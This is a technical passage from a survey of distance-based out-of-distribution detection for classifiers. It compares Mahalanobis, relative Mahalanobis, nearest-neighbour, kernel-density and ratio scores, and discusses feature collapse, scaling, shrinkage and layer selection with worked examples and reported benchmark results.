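where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the features around their class means, $\Sigma_T$ is their covariance around the overall mean, and $\operatorname{tr}$ adds up the variances. They treat a layer as collapsed if $r$ is below 0.2.

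### Whether tighter classes hurt detection

Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, tested what happens when training pulls each class together more strongly. CenterLoss is an additional penalty on the squared distance between each feature vector $z_i$ and a learned centre $c_{y_i}$ for its class:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{center}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert z_i - c_{y_i} \rVert^2$$

Ray trained ResNet-18, a small image network with four stages, on CIFAR-10. The main version joined 128 features from the second stage, which capture texture and colour, with 512 from the fourth, which capture more of the content. Another layer compressed the combined features to 512 numbers. Ray scaled the resulting vectors to equal length and computed each one's Mahalanobis distance from the nearest class mean. A small scoring network combined this distance with similarity to the class means and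 the entropy of the softmax probabilities.

Ray trained the scoring network to separate CIFAR-10 images from random noise and 5,000 photographs of house numbers. The test sets were other house numbers, noise, and images from 50 CIFAR-100 classes with no direct counterpart in CIFAR-10. The OOD AUROCs were:

| Version | House numbers | New classes | Noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages, with CenterLoss | 0.916 | 0.896 | 0.998 | 0.937 |
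| Two stages, without CenterLoss | 0.937 | 0.908 | 1.000 | 0.948 |
| Fourth stage only, with CenterLoss | 0.899 | 0.897 | 0.986 | 0.927 |

Removing CenterLoss raised the average by 0.012 and lowered classification accuracy from 93.4% to 93.1%. Ray suggests that CenterLoss brings the classes too close together and leaves some directions with almost no variance, which makes Mahalanobis distance unreliable. But Ray trained the version without CenterLoss only once. Five runs with CenterLoss, differing only in random seed, had averages from 0.921 to 0.945, with a standard deviation of 0.0085, so the apparent gain is only about 1.4 standard deviations.

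Adding the second stage had a similarly small effect, also measured on one seed. Detection improved on house numbers and noise but not on new classes. This pattern is still plausible, because house numbers and noise have unusual textures.

Ray also reports much lower averages for standard methods, including 0.897 for nearest-neighbour distance and 0.679 for ordinary Mahalanobis distance. These comparisons are weak evidence about the features, because the standard methods had no training on house numbers or noise and used a network with an accuracy of only 87%.

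Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, found the opposite. Across the layers of a network trained on 100 ImageNet classes, stronger collapse correlated with better detection (correlation 0.77). They then built a network whose main part kept its features spread out, followed by two fixed layers designed to collapse them. On average across eight unfamiliar image sets, 65% of images passed as familiar using the collapsed features, compared with 88% using the spread-out ones.

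Harun and colleagues used an energy score, which is computed from the logits and doesn't depend on the covariance of the features, so their result doesn't refute Ray. The layers they compared also differed in depth, not just in collapse. Neither experiment settles whether tighter classes help a distance score, and neither is a good reason to add CenterLoss to improve one.

The collapsed features were much worse for learning new classes. A small classifier trained on them got 66% of images from the new classes wrong, compared with 42% for one trained on the spread-out features. A developer may therefore want to use one layer to find unfamiliar inputs and another to learn from their labels.

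### Preventing collapse, or measuring before it

Spectral normalisation is the usual way to impose the limit on residual corrections described earlier. It divides each weight matrix by the most that matrix can stretch a vector, then multiplies the result by a chosen constant. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes it as faster and more stable than an older method that penalises the network's gradients. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021), a network with residual connections and spectral normalisation produced close to ideal uncertainty estimates on a two-dimensional toy problem.

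The theory explains less of this success than it seems to. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) reports that developers usually get better results with a limit too loose to guarantee that distances are preserved. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) attributes most of the protection to the residual connections themselves, which carry each input forward alongside the correction. It also reports that forcing a digit classifier to encode colour lowered its performance on coloured digits, so preserving more information can do harm.

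Spectral normalisation requires retraining, so it can't help someone who has only a finished classifier. Jimenez and Katzfuss instead measure at an earlier layer that has not yet collapsed. In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, spectral normalisation delayed collapse until the end of the network. Without it, some earlier layers still had plenty of variation within classes, and assigning each image to the nearest class mean was about as accurate in those layers as in the last layer.

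Distance can be measured in the features of an earlier layer instead of the last. In a test on networks trained on handwritten digits, with photographs of clothing as unfamiliar inputs, this change raised OOD AUROC from 0.93 to 1.00 for VGG-16, which has no residual connections. A ResNet-18 scored 0.99 with its last layer, with an earlier one and with spectral normalisation, so the test was too easy to show which was best.

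### Scaling and whitening the features

Even when the features contain the right information, their scale can hide it. The length of a feature vector often depends on how strongly an image activates the network, which can have little to do with how familiar the image is. Müller and Hein (2025) found in *Mahalanobis++* that short vectors tended to get a low Mahalanobis distance whether or not the image was familiar. For example, a plain black image often produces weak activations and is mistaken for a familiar one.

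Their remedy is to divide each feature vector by its length before estimating the class means and covariance, and to do the same to every new input:

$$\hat{h}(x) = \frac{h(x)}{\lVert h(x) \rVert}$$

Scaling lowered the average FPR@95 of 44 ImageNet classifiers from 42.5% to 34.9% on five collections of unfamiliar images. Before scaling, a CLIP-based classifier let through more than 10% of the images in 14 of 17 sets of simple synthetic images, and after scaling it did so in none.

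Scaling the feature vectors to the same length made detection slightly worse for three of the 44 classifiers. Two of these were vision transformers trained with a particular mix of augmentation and regularisation, and the lengths of their feature vectors already varied about as much as Mahalanobis distance assumes. Scaling also discards any useful information in the length, and it cannot restore information lost through feature collapse.

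Whitening removes differences in scale between directions by rotating and rescaling the features so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction. Mahalanobis distance is straight-line distance after whitening with the within-class covariance. But whitening also magnifies directions in which the training data barely vary. If the training features have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, then after whitening, a deviation of 0.05 in the second direction counts as much as a deviation of 5 in the first, even if the smaller deviation is only noise.

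*ReMaD* (Bolluyt and Comaniciu, 2026) removes the directions with the least variance. It normally keeps enough directions to account for 99% of the variance within classes, but only 95% if the variance is spread over many directions. Choosing directions this way requires no unfamiliar images, but a new kind of input may differ from the training data in one of the removed directions.

A gentler method is shrinkage, which moves every variance towards the average. With a shrinkage weight $\gamma$, a variance $\lambda$ becomes

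$$(1-\gamma)\lambda + \gamma\bar{\lambda}$$

where $\bar{\lambda}$ is the average variance. If $\bar{\lambda} = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the variance of 0.0001 in the example becomes about 0.1, and the deviation of 0.05 counts as 0.16 instead of 5. The Ledoit–Wolf method calculates $\gamma$ from the training data, so there is nothing to tune.

Scaling matters even more after supervised contrastive training, which separates the classes, much as Mandelbaum and Weinshall's training objective did, according to the angles between feature vectors. The training does not control the lengths. Müller and Hein's collection includes one ResNet-50 trained this way and one trained ordinarily, with these values of FPR@95:

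| Score | Ordinary training | Supervised contrastive training |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 72.0% | 54.0% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 67.8% | 47.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 49.5% | 95.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance after scaling | 52.0% | 44.5% |

Contrastive training helped every score except unscaled Mahalanobis distance, which became almost useless. This comparison covers a single pair of networks, and the contrastive one was less accurate, at 78.7% against 80.9%.

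### Using earlier layers

Early layers respond to edges, textures and colours, so they should be good at detecting covariate shift. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) supports this, but the best layer differed between shifts, and the paper identified it using an oracle that had access to the unfamiliar images. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) found that replacing the final layer with a single intermediate one brought at best small and inconsistent gains.

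Joining layers avoids having to bet on one. Hossain, Bhuian and colleagues (2026), in *MM++*, always keep the last hidden layer and add an earlier one, chosen from the training data alone. For each layer, they calculate how evenly the variance is spread over the available directions, using the entropy $H_l$ of the variances divided by the number of dimensions $D_l$. They choose the layer $l$ where this falls most sharply from the layer before:

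$$\Delta_l = \frac{H_{l-1}}{D_{l-1}} - \frac{H_l}{D_l}$$

A sharp fall means the network has just compressed its features. One method scales the vectors from both layers to equal length, joins them, and computes one Mahalanobis distance. The combined distance can detect an input that looks normal in each layer separately but has an unusual combination of features.

Hossain and colleagues tested a vision transformer using a version of ImageNet in which some classes have very few images. Müller and Hein's method had an OOD AUROC of 0.749 on corrupted images with the last layer alone, and adding an earlier layer raised this to 0.844. On NINCO, a collection of new object classes, the OOD AUROC rose only from 0.904 to 0.913. As in Ray's experiment, the earlier layer helped mainly with changes in appearance.

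Shrinkage was essential to this gain. Without it, the two layers scored only 0.761 on the corrupted images, and when the selection was allowed to leave out the last layer, the score fell to 0.735. Adding layers did not reliably improve performance, which dropped with a third layer and recovered only with more.

The size of the activations is another reason to use few layers. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) points out that a modern network's activations can exceed a million dimensions, which harms distance-based methods. Developers usually shrink an image layer's activations by averaging each feature over all positions in the image, but the average doesn't show whether a feature responded weakly everywhere or strongly in one place.

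Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyst*, recover some of this information from the last layer before averaging. They take each feature's highest activation, cap extreme values, add up the results and multiply an existing detection score by the sum. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, this reduced the FPR@95 of an energy score from 35.5% to 16.6%. The method also improved nearest-neighbour distance, but for near-OOD inputs it brought only marginal gains over the best existing method.

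The choice of features also depends on which distance measure is used. In *COMBOOD* (2026), nearest-neighbour distance on the last hidden layer outperformed a Mahalanobis method on both near and far out-of-distribution inputs. Giving the Mahalanobis method the same features slowed it down without improving it.

### Using a large pretrained encoder

A network pretrained on a broader collection can learn to represent differences that its final task does not need. In Müller and Hein's tests, ImageNet classifiers pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 classes, did much better than versions of the same architecture trained only on the usual 1,000 classes. With scaled Mahalanobis distance, pretraining lowered FPR@95 from 44.6% to 24.3% for ConvNeXt-B and from 40.1% to 26.7% for SwinV2-B. Some of this advantage may come from pretraining on objects that the tests count as new.

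A developer can also use an encoder without training it further. Bolluyt and Comaniciu tested three CLIP-type encoders, which learn by matching images with captions. Calculating the class means and covariance takes only one pass over the new task's training images. Storing them takes 2 to 6 megabytes per task, so one encoder can serve many classifiers.

The hardest case was a set of breast cancer images with three classes: dividing cells, cells that resemble them, and background tissue. Matching images to written class names classified 22% to 31% of them correctly. Assigning each image to the nearest class mean by reduced Mahalanobis distance classified 81% to 84% correctly. The encoders therefore captured useful differences between the classes that matching to class names missed. The AUROC for detecting out-of-distribution images was 0.82 to 0.89 for similar medical images and above 0.99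 for very different ones.

Whitening was particularly important for these general-purpose features. With OpenAI's original CLIP encoder and ImageNet as the familiar data, straight-line distance scored 0.50 on far-OOD images, no better than chance. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.77, and removing the low-variance directions raised this to 0.82. On near-OOD images, this last method scored only 0.66, or 0.76 with the best of the three encoders.

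If the deployed classifier is a different network from the encoder, it may fail on an image that is close to the training data in the encoder's features, and the distance won't reveal the problem. Running two networks also takes more compute.

There is less evidence for text and code. In Balachandran's tests on newsgroup posts, distance missed much of the information in the features. In a study of software-vulnerability detectors, an early layer of an encoder not trained on the task separated shifts best. So we can't assume the last layer is the best choice for every kind of input.

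### Picking a layer without seeing the shift

The following procedure uses only familiar data. It combines Jimenez and Katzfuss's test for collapse with the safeguards that helped in the other experiments, and nobody has yet tested the whole combination.

1. Extract features from several layers for the training data and for a labelled validation set. Average image features over positions and scale each vector to equal length.
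2. For each layer, calculate the within-class share of variance $r$ on the training data and the accuracy of assigning each validation input to the nearest class mean.
3. Among layers with $r$ above 0.2, choose the one with the highest accuracy. The cutoff comes from experiments on small images, so if a layer is close to it, consider the layers on either side.
4. If the chosen layer is the last hidden layer, use it alone. Otherwise, join the two, and use shrinkage if the distance needs a covariance matrix.
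5. If no uncollapsed layer classifies the validation data well, repeat the process with a pretrained encoder.
6. Fix the choice before testing it on unfamiliar inputs. If the results lead to a different choice, use new unfamiliar inputs, preferably from another kind of shift, for the next test.

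## Computing the distance

After choosing the features, a developer needs a rule that turns an input's feature vector into a single number. Some rules summarise each class by a mean and a spread, which takes little memory but describes an irregular class badly. Others compare the input with individual training examples. These rules work for a class of any shape, but they need more memory and computation, and a single bad example affects them more.

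In the formulas below, $z$ is the feature vector of an input $x$. The training data consist of $N$ examples with $D$ features each, divided among $K$ classes.

### Mahalanobis distance

In 2018, Lee, Lee and colleagues, in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, modelled each class as a Gaussian. Every class $c$ has its own mean $\mu_c$, but all classes share one covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

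$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} z_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^\top$$

The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

$$M(x) = \min_c\, (z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c)$$

Some papers take the square root, which leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged.

To see the effect of $\Sigma^{-1}$, suppose a class has its mean at (0, 0), a variance of 4 in the first feature and 0.25 in the second, and no correlation between the two features.

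| Point | Euclidean distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | $\sqrt{3^2/4} = 1.5$ |
| (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | $\sqrt{1.5^2/0.25} = 3$ |

Training examples typically deviate by 2 in the first feature, so a deviation of 3 is unremarkable. In the second feature they typically deviate by only 0.5, so a deviation of 1.5 is large.

Lee and colleagues had a theoretical reason for sharing the covariance. If each class is Gaussian with the same covariance, the terms quadratic in $z$ cancel when classes are compared, and the class probabilities take exactly the softmax form. They inferred that the features of a softmax classifier might be roughly Gaussian. The inference is loose, because many other distributions also lead to softmax probabilities, but they found some support for it when assigning test images to the nearest class mean proved about as accurate as the softmax classifier.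 Sharing also helps in practice because all $N$ examples contribute to one matrix.

To use the method, a developer:

1. runs the network once over the training data and computes the class means and the covariance matrix;
2. inverts the matrix, after shrinkage if it is close to singular;
3. computes the distance from each new input to every class mean and keeps the smallest.

The method stores $KD + D^2$ numbers. For 1,000 classes and 2,048 features, that is about 6.2 million numbers, or 25 megabytes, and scoring an input takes about as many multiplications. Neither figure depends on the size of the training set. Adding a class requires only computing its mean and updating the covariance, which is convenient when people have just labelled its first examples.

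Mahalanobis distance fails when a class has more than one typical form. Suppose half the training examples of a class lie in a tight clump around (−5, 0) and the other half around (5, 0). The class mean is (0, 0), so an input at the origin has a distance of zero, the lowest possible, although it lies about 5 from any training example. An ordinary member of the class at (5, 0) has a larger distance, about $5/\sqrt{25} = 1$, because the two clumps give the first feature a variance of about 25. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the mean and covariance are already correct. Treating the clumps as separate classes or measuring distance to individual examples would solve the problem.

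### Relative Mahalanobis distance

To stop irrelevant directions from hiding the important ones, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, proposed subtracting a background distance $M_0$. To get it, a developer fits one more Gaussian to all the training data, ignoring the class labels:

$$R(x) = \min_c \big[ M_c(x) - M_0(x) \big]$$

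Here $M_c(x)$ is the squared distance to class $c$. The value of $R$ can be negative, so it is not strictly a distance. Apart from constants, $R$ is the logarithm of a density ratio like those discussed earlier.

Ren and colleagues demonstrated the benefit on simulated data with 1,024 features. Two classes have means of −1 and 1 in the first feature, and the unfamiliar inputs have means of −3 and 3. The other 1,023 features have the same distribution for every input, and the standard deviation is 0.25 throughout. An unfamiliar input is therefore 8 standard deviations from the nearest class mean in the first feature, which adds about 64 to its squared distance. The other features add about 1,023 to every input's squared distance, with a standard deviation of 45. Their contributions to two random inputs typically differ by about 64, which is as much as the first feature adds for an unfamiliar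 input. As a result, Mahalanobis distance had an OOD AUROC of only 0.83.

The class Gaussians and the background Gaussian are nearly identical in the irrelevant features, so the subtraction removes those features' contribution. Familiar inputs then score near 0 and unfamiliar ones near 56, and the AUROC rises to 1.00.

The subtraction also removes useful evidence. If an input lies 100 standard deviations from the training data in a feature that doesn't separate the classes, its Mahalanobis distance is very large, but its relative distance is close to that of an ordinary input. The relative version should therefore be better at detecting new classes that resemble the known ones than at detecting changes in appearance. It also needs a second covariance matrix, which brings the storage in the earlier example to about 42 megabytes.

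### Nearest-neighbour distance

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, dropped the Gaussian assumption. They scale every feature vector to length 1, store the training vectors, and measure the distance from a new input to its $k$-th closest training example:

$$r_k(x) = \lVert \hat{z} - \hat{z}_{(k)} \rVert, \qquad \hat{z} = \frac{z}{\lVert z \rVert}$$

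The score uses no class labels. In the example with two clumps, the origin correctly gets a distance of about 5 on the unscaled features. In their ImageNet experiments, however, leaving out the scaling raised FPR@95 by 61 percentage points.

If the $k$-th neighbour is at distance $r_k$, the estimated density of the training data around the input is $k/(N v_D r_k^D)$, where $N$ is the number of training examples, $D$ is the number of dimensions, and $v_D$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. Sun and colleagues proved that a threshold on $r_k$ gives the same decisions as an ideal detector that uses the estimated densities, provided that unfamiliar inputs are equally likely everywhere outside the dense regions. This assumption fails for new classes that resemble known ones.

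Nearest-neighbor search needs more memory and computation as the training set grows. Storing 2,048 features for each of a million training images takes about 8 gigabytes, over 300 times as much as the Mahalanobis statistics, and an exact search takes about 2 billion multiplications per input. Updating the reference data also typically means maintaining an index of stored features, according to *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026).

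Searching only a sample of the training data removes most of the added time. Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of the ImageNet training images and reduced $k$ from 1,000 to 10. FPR@95 rose only from 38.5% to 39.2%, and the total time per image fell from 10.5 to 7.0 milliseconds, the same as for softmax confidence alone. Their Mahalanobis detectors took 28 to 36 milliseconds, even though computing that distance takes far less arithmetic than a nearest-neighbor search, so measured times probably depend more on the implementation than on the formula.

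### Kernel density

A kernel density estimate places a small Gaussian bump on each training example and adds up the bumps at the new input. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, used the negative logarithm of this density as one of their surprise scores. With a single bandwidth $b$ for the width of the bumps, and without constants, it is

$$L(x) = -\log\left( \frac{1}{N_c} \sum_{i} e^{-\lVert z - z_i \rVert^2 / 2b^2} \right)$$

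The sum covers the $N_c$ training examples that the network assigns to the same class $c$ as the new input. Kim and colleagues first discard features that barely vary. A developer then chooses a bandwidth, stores the remaining features and evaluates the sum for every input. This takes about as much storage and arithmetic as an exact nearest-neighbour search through one class.

The bandwidth determines what the score measures. When $b$ is very small, the closest example dominates the sum, and the ranking approaches that of nearest-neighbour distance. When $b$ is very large, the ranking approaches that of Euclidean distance from the class mean. The two clumps show both cases, if each clump is treated as a single point:

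| Bandwidth | Score at the empty origin | Score at (5, 0), inside a clump |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

With a bandwidth of 10, the origin scores as more familiar than a real member of the class, even though there is no training data near it. Mahalanobis distance produces the same error.

The estimate can also vary from one training run to the next. Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, trained the same digit classifier 100 times and tested each copy on images that an attacker's algorithm had altered to cause mistakes. The OOD AUROC of the kernel density score ranged from 0.88 to 0.96. The bandwidth affected the average AUROC and its spread. Scott's rule and Silverman's rule, two standard formulas for choosing the bandwidth, worked well.

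### Ratio scores

A ratio score compares the distance to the predicted class with the distance to another class. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, defined the trust score as

$$T(x) = \frac{\text{distance from } x \text{ to the nearest other class}}{\text{distance from } x \text{ to the predicted class}}$$

A high value is a reason to trust the prediction, unlike a high distance score. A value below 1 means some other class is closer than the predicted one. Before computing it, Jiang and colleagues remove a fraction of the examples from each class, choosing those whose 10th-nearest neighbour within the class is furthest away. They then measure the distance to the closest remaining example of each class.

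Kim and colleagues' distance-based surprise adequacy starts from the closest training example $a$ that the network assigns to the predicted class. It then finds the example $b$ closest to $a$ among those that the network assigns to any other class:

$$S(x) = \frac{\lVert z - z_a \rVert}{\lVert z_a - z_b \rVert}$$

The second distance starts from $a$ rather than from the new input, so a developer can compute it in advance for every training example.

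Both ratios respond to closeness to a class boundary as well as to unfamiliarity. Suppose that on a line there are training cats at 0 and 8 and a training dog at 10, and that the classifier predicts "cat" for four new inputs:

| Input | Distance to nearest training example | Trust score | Surprise adequacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 8.95 | 0.95 | 1.1 | 0.48 |
| −100 | 100 | 1.1 | 10 |

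The inputs at 1 and 7 are equally far from a training cat, but the prediction at 7 is less safe by both ratios because a dog is nearby. The trust score is the same for a borderline input at 8.95 and a very strange one at −100, since the distances to the two classes become nearly equal far from all the data and their ratio approaches 1. Surprise adequacy keeps growing with distance because its denominator depends only on the training examples.

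The sensitivity to boundaries may help a developer catch errors, since classifiers often misclassify inputs near boundaries. It is a drawback for finding unfamiliar inputs, because ordinary borderline cases would take up some of the labeling budget.

Jiang and colleagues proved that, with enough data and well-separated classes, the classifier agrees with the best possible classifier when the trust score is high and disagrees with it when the score is low. Agreement doesn't guarantee correctness, because even the best possible classifier is often wrong where classes overlap.

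Computing the scores requires the stored training examples, so it takes similar resources to computing nearest-neighbour distance. On a laptop, the original code for surprise adequacy took 28 milliseconds per digit image with 60,000 training images. Weiss and colleagues reduced this to 1.3 milliseconds by processing images in batches and in parallel. Using a random third of the training data lowered detection by less than 1%.

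### What goes wrong in practice

**Too few examples for the covariance.** A covariance matrix for 2,048 features contains about 2.1 million distinct numbers. With fewer than $D + K$ training examples, the shared matrix has no inverse at all. With somewhat more, the inverse exists but is unreliable. Suppose every feature truly has a variance of 1. According to the Marchenko–Pastur law, a result about large random matrices, the estimated variances along the matrix's principal directions spread out as follows:

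| Examples per feature | Smallest estimated variance | Largest estimated variance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 1.2 |

With two examples per feature, a squared deviation in the worst direction counts almost 12 times as much as it should.

*Why Out-of-distribution Detection in CNNs Does Not Like Mahalanobis* (Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski, 2021) simulated two Gaussian classes with 1,000 training examples each. With 1,000 features, Mahalanobis distance detected unfamiliar inputs no better than chance. The local outlier factor, which divides the density of training examples around an input's neighbours by the density around the input, still had an AUROC above 0.80.

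Shrinkage is one remedy. Another is the reduced-rank distance of Bolluyt and Comaniciu, which uses only the $q$ directions with the most variance:

$$M_q(x) = \min_c \sum_{j=1}^{q} \frac{\big(v_j^\top (z-\mu_c)\big)^2}{\lambda_j}$$

Here $v_j$ is a principal direction of the within-class covariance and $\lambda_j$ is the variance along it. Setting $q = D$ gives ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

**Effect of dimension.** For two random points with $D$ independent features of variance 1, the squared distance averages $2D$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{8D}$, so the relative variation is $\sqrt{2/D}$. This is 100% for 2 features but only 3% for 2,048. With 2,048 independent features, almost all training examples are about equally far from a new input, and a real difference in a few features barely changes the total distance. A trained network's features are strongly correlated, so they behave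 like a much smaller number of independent features, but removing uninformative directions can still help. Jiang and colleagues reduced their image features to 20 dimensions before computing trust scores.

**Duplicates.** If a training set contains 50 copies of one odd photograph, inputs near it have 50 close neighbours, so nearest-neighbour distance with $k = 50$ wrongly indicates that the region is well supported. Kernel density has the same problem, but Mahalanobis distance hardly changes unless the copies make up a noticeable share of the class. Removing near-copies is safe for scores based on the closest example. Weiss and colleagues note that dropping one of two examples less than $\epsilon$ apart raises the distance to the closest example by at most $\epsilon$. They advise against it for kernel density because it would flatten the dense regions the method is meant to measure.

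**Wrong labels.** One mislabelled example in a class of 1,000 moves the class mean only a thousandth of the way towards that example. Lee and colleagues found that Mahalanobis distance still detected unfamiliar images well when they gave random labels to up to 40% of the training images. The trust score is more vulnerable, because a single dog labelled "cat" can make nearby dogs look close to the cat class. Filtering each class separately helps, since a mislabelled dog usually lies far from the real cats. Surprise adequacy uses the network's predictions for the training data, so a wrong label affects it only if the network learned the mistake. Plain nearest-neighbour distance doesn't use labels.

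**The choice of $k$.** A small $k$ makes the score depend on a few examples, which may be copies or outliers. A large $k$ penalises rare classes. If a class has only 30 training examples and $k$ is 50, the 50th neighbour of even its most typical member belongs to another class, so the whole class looks unfamiliar. Sun and colleagues chose $k$ by validation from ten values between 1 and 5,000:

| Training data | Chosen $k$ | $k$ as a share of one class |
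|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 40% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | about 100% |

No simple rule for choosing $k$ is apparent from these values. If the developer uses only a sample of the training data, $k$ should shrink in proportion. Averaging the distances to all $k$ nearest neighbours worked about as well as using only the distance to the $k$-th.

Nearest-neighbour distance doesn't account for differences in density between classes. An input at distance 1 from its nearest neighbours is unusual if they are 0.1 apart, but ordinary if they are 2 apart. The local outlier factor adjusts for density, and would be about 10 in the first case and 1 in the second.

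### The original comparisons

Lee and colleagues tested Mahalanobis distance on a CIFAR-10 network, using photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar inputs. The distance had an OOD AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.90 for softmax confidence. Combining several layers and slightly adjusting each image before scoring it raised the AUROC to 0.99. But they tuned the settings for these additions on 1,000 familiar and 1,000 unfamiliar images, and a developer seldom has the unfamiliar ones. When they tuned the settings on artificially altered training images instead, the AUROC was 0.96. For a CIFAR-100 network of the same type, this change in tuning lowered the AUROC from 0.98 to 0.84, compared with 0.80 for softmax confidence.

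Jiang and colleagues tested how well the trust score separates correct predictions from errors. On five small datasets with few features, it did consistently better than the classifier's own confidence for neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. The advantage shrank as the classifier became more accurate. The trust score gave little or no improvement on MNIST, Street View House Numbers and CIFAR-10, and they describe their CIFAR-100 result as essentially negative.

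The tests of Ren and colleagues concentrated on new classes that resemble the known ones. These are some of their OOD AUROCs:

| Familiar and unfamiliar data | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, trained from scratch | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Known and new bacteria, trained from scratch | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| User requests, general language model | 0.75 | 0.92 | none |
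| User requests, after fine-tuning | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Relative distance helped greatly with features from a general-purpose model but hardly at all after fine-tuning, perhaps because fine-tuning had already suppressed the irrelevant directions. On the bacterial DNA, ordinary Mahalanobis distance reached 0.66 early in training, then got worse as the classifier became more accurate. A developer who tests only one checkpoint could miss such a decline.

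Sun and colleagues then compared nearest-neighbour distance with Mahalanobis distance on ordinarily trained networks. Averaged over several unfamiliar image sets, FPR@95 was:

| Score | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 57.7% | 67.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 37.9% | 87.4% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 30.8% | 54.0% |

The results behind these averages vary widely by dataset. For the CIFAR-10 network, Mahalanobis distance failed to flag 9% of house numbers and nearest-neighbour distance 25%, but for photographs of places they missed 84% and 51%. Sun and colleagues blame Mahalanobis distance's assumption that the features of each class are Gaussian, and a statistical test did reject that assumption. With thousands of examples, though, such a test rejects it even when the departures from a Gaussian are harmless.

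The ranking may not hold for other networks, since Müller and Hein found that the performance of Mahalanobis distance varies considerably between networks. The better distance probably depends on both the network and the unfamiliar images.

### Results from 2026

Several newer methods modify or combine the older distances. *MahaVar* (2026), for example, adds a term for the variance of the distances between an input and all the class means. A typical image of a cat is close to one mean and far from the others, so its distances vary a lot, while an unfamiliar input may be moderately far from all of them. *MahaVar* had the best OOD AUROC and FPR@95 of the methods tested on ImageNet, averaged over three network architectures.

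*COMBOOD* combines nearest-neighbour distance with a Mahalanobis distance computed from different features, namely the highest and lowest values that enter each activation layer. If $m(x)$ is this second distance and $n$ the number of feature dimensions, the score is, apart from a constant,

$$C(x) = -\sqrt{n}\,\log r_k(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\, m(x)^2$$

Higher values mean more familiar. There are no weights to tune, although $\sqrt{n}$ in effect sets the balance between the two parts. To stabilise $m$, its designers standardise the features and add 1 to each variance in the covariance matrix. The combined score had these OOD AUROCs:

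| Familiar data | Near OOD: nearest-neighbour | Near OOD: combined | Far OOD: nearest-neighbour | Far OOD: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.906 | 0.911 | 0.930 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.802 | 0.788 | 0.824 | 0.859 |
| ImageNet | 0.808 | 0.814 | 0.980 | 0.984 |

The gains are mostly small, and on near-OOD inputs for CIFAR-100 the combination did worse than nearest-neighbour distance alone. For CIFAR-100, the extreme values were better than nearest neighbours at detecting house numbers (0.988 against 0.842) but worse at detecting CIFAR-10 images (0.680 against 0.770), so adding them helped with the house numbers and hurt with the CIFAR-10 images. Scoring took 5.4 milliseconds per image for the ImageNet network.

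Bolluyt and Comaniciu compared their reduced-rank distance with Euclidean and ordinary Mahalanobis distance, using three encoders and four datasets, each with near and far inputs. The reduced-rank distance performed best in 22 of 24 comparisons. Ordinary Mahalanobis distance accounted for most of the improvement over Euclidean distance, and reducing the rank usually added less than 0.02 to the AUROC on near inputs. They did not test nearest-neighbour distance, so their results don't show whether a developer should prefer it to the reduced-rank distance for a general encoder.

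*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) compares 21 detectors on eight networks, using unfamiliar images from ImageNet's own validation set. Some form of Mahalanobis distance was the best detector for six of the eight networks. The best combination was relative Mahalanobis distance with scaled features from DINOv3-7B, a very large pretrained encoder, but it still let through 64.4% of the unfamiliar images. For a ResNet-50, the best detector let through 80.2%. The best detector beat the next-best by only 2.8 percentage points for DINOv3-7B and 2.1 for the ResNet-50, so changing the distance formula has much less effect than a developer might hope.

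### Which measure suits which data

It is sensible to start with Mahalanobis distance on scaled features and nearest-neighbour distance on a sample of the training data, since both are cheap. The data may also give a reason to prefer a particular measure:

| Data | Measure to try | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One compact cluster per class, with many more examples than features | Mahalanobis distance | Treats gaps inside a class as familiar |
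| New classes likely to resemble known ones, with features from a general encoder | Relative Mahalanobis distance | Discounts directions that do not separate the known classes |
| Few examples per feature, or many directions with almost no variance | Mahalanobis distance with shrinkage or reduced rank | May discard the direction in which a new input differs |
| Classes with several clumps or irregular shapes | Nearest-neighbour distance | Needs stored examples and a suitable $k$ |
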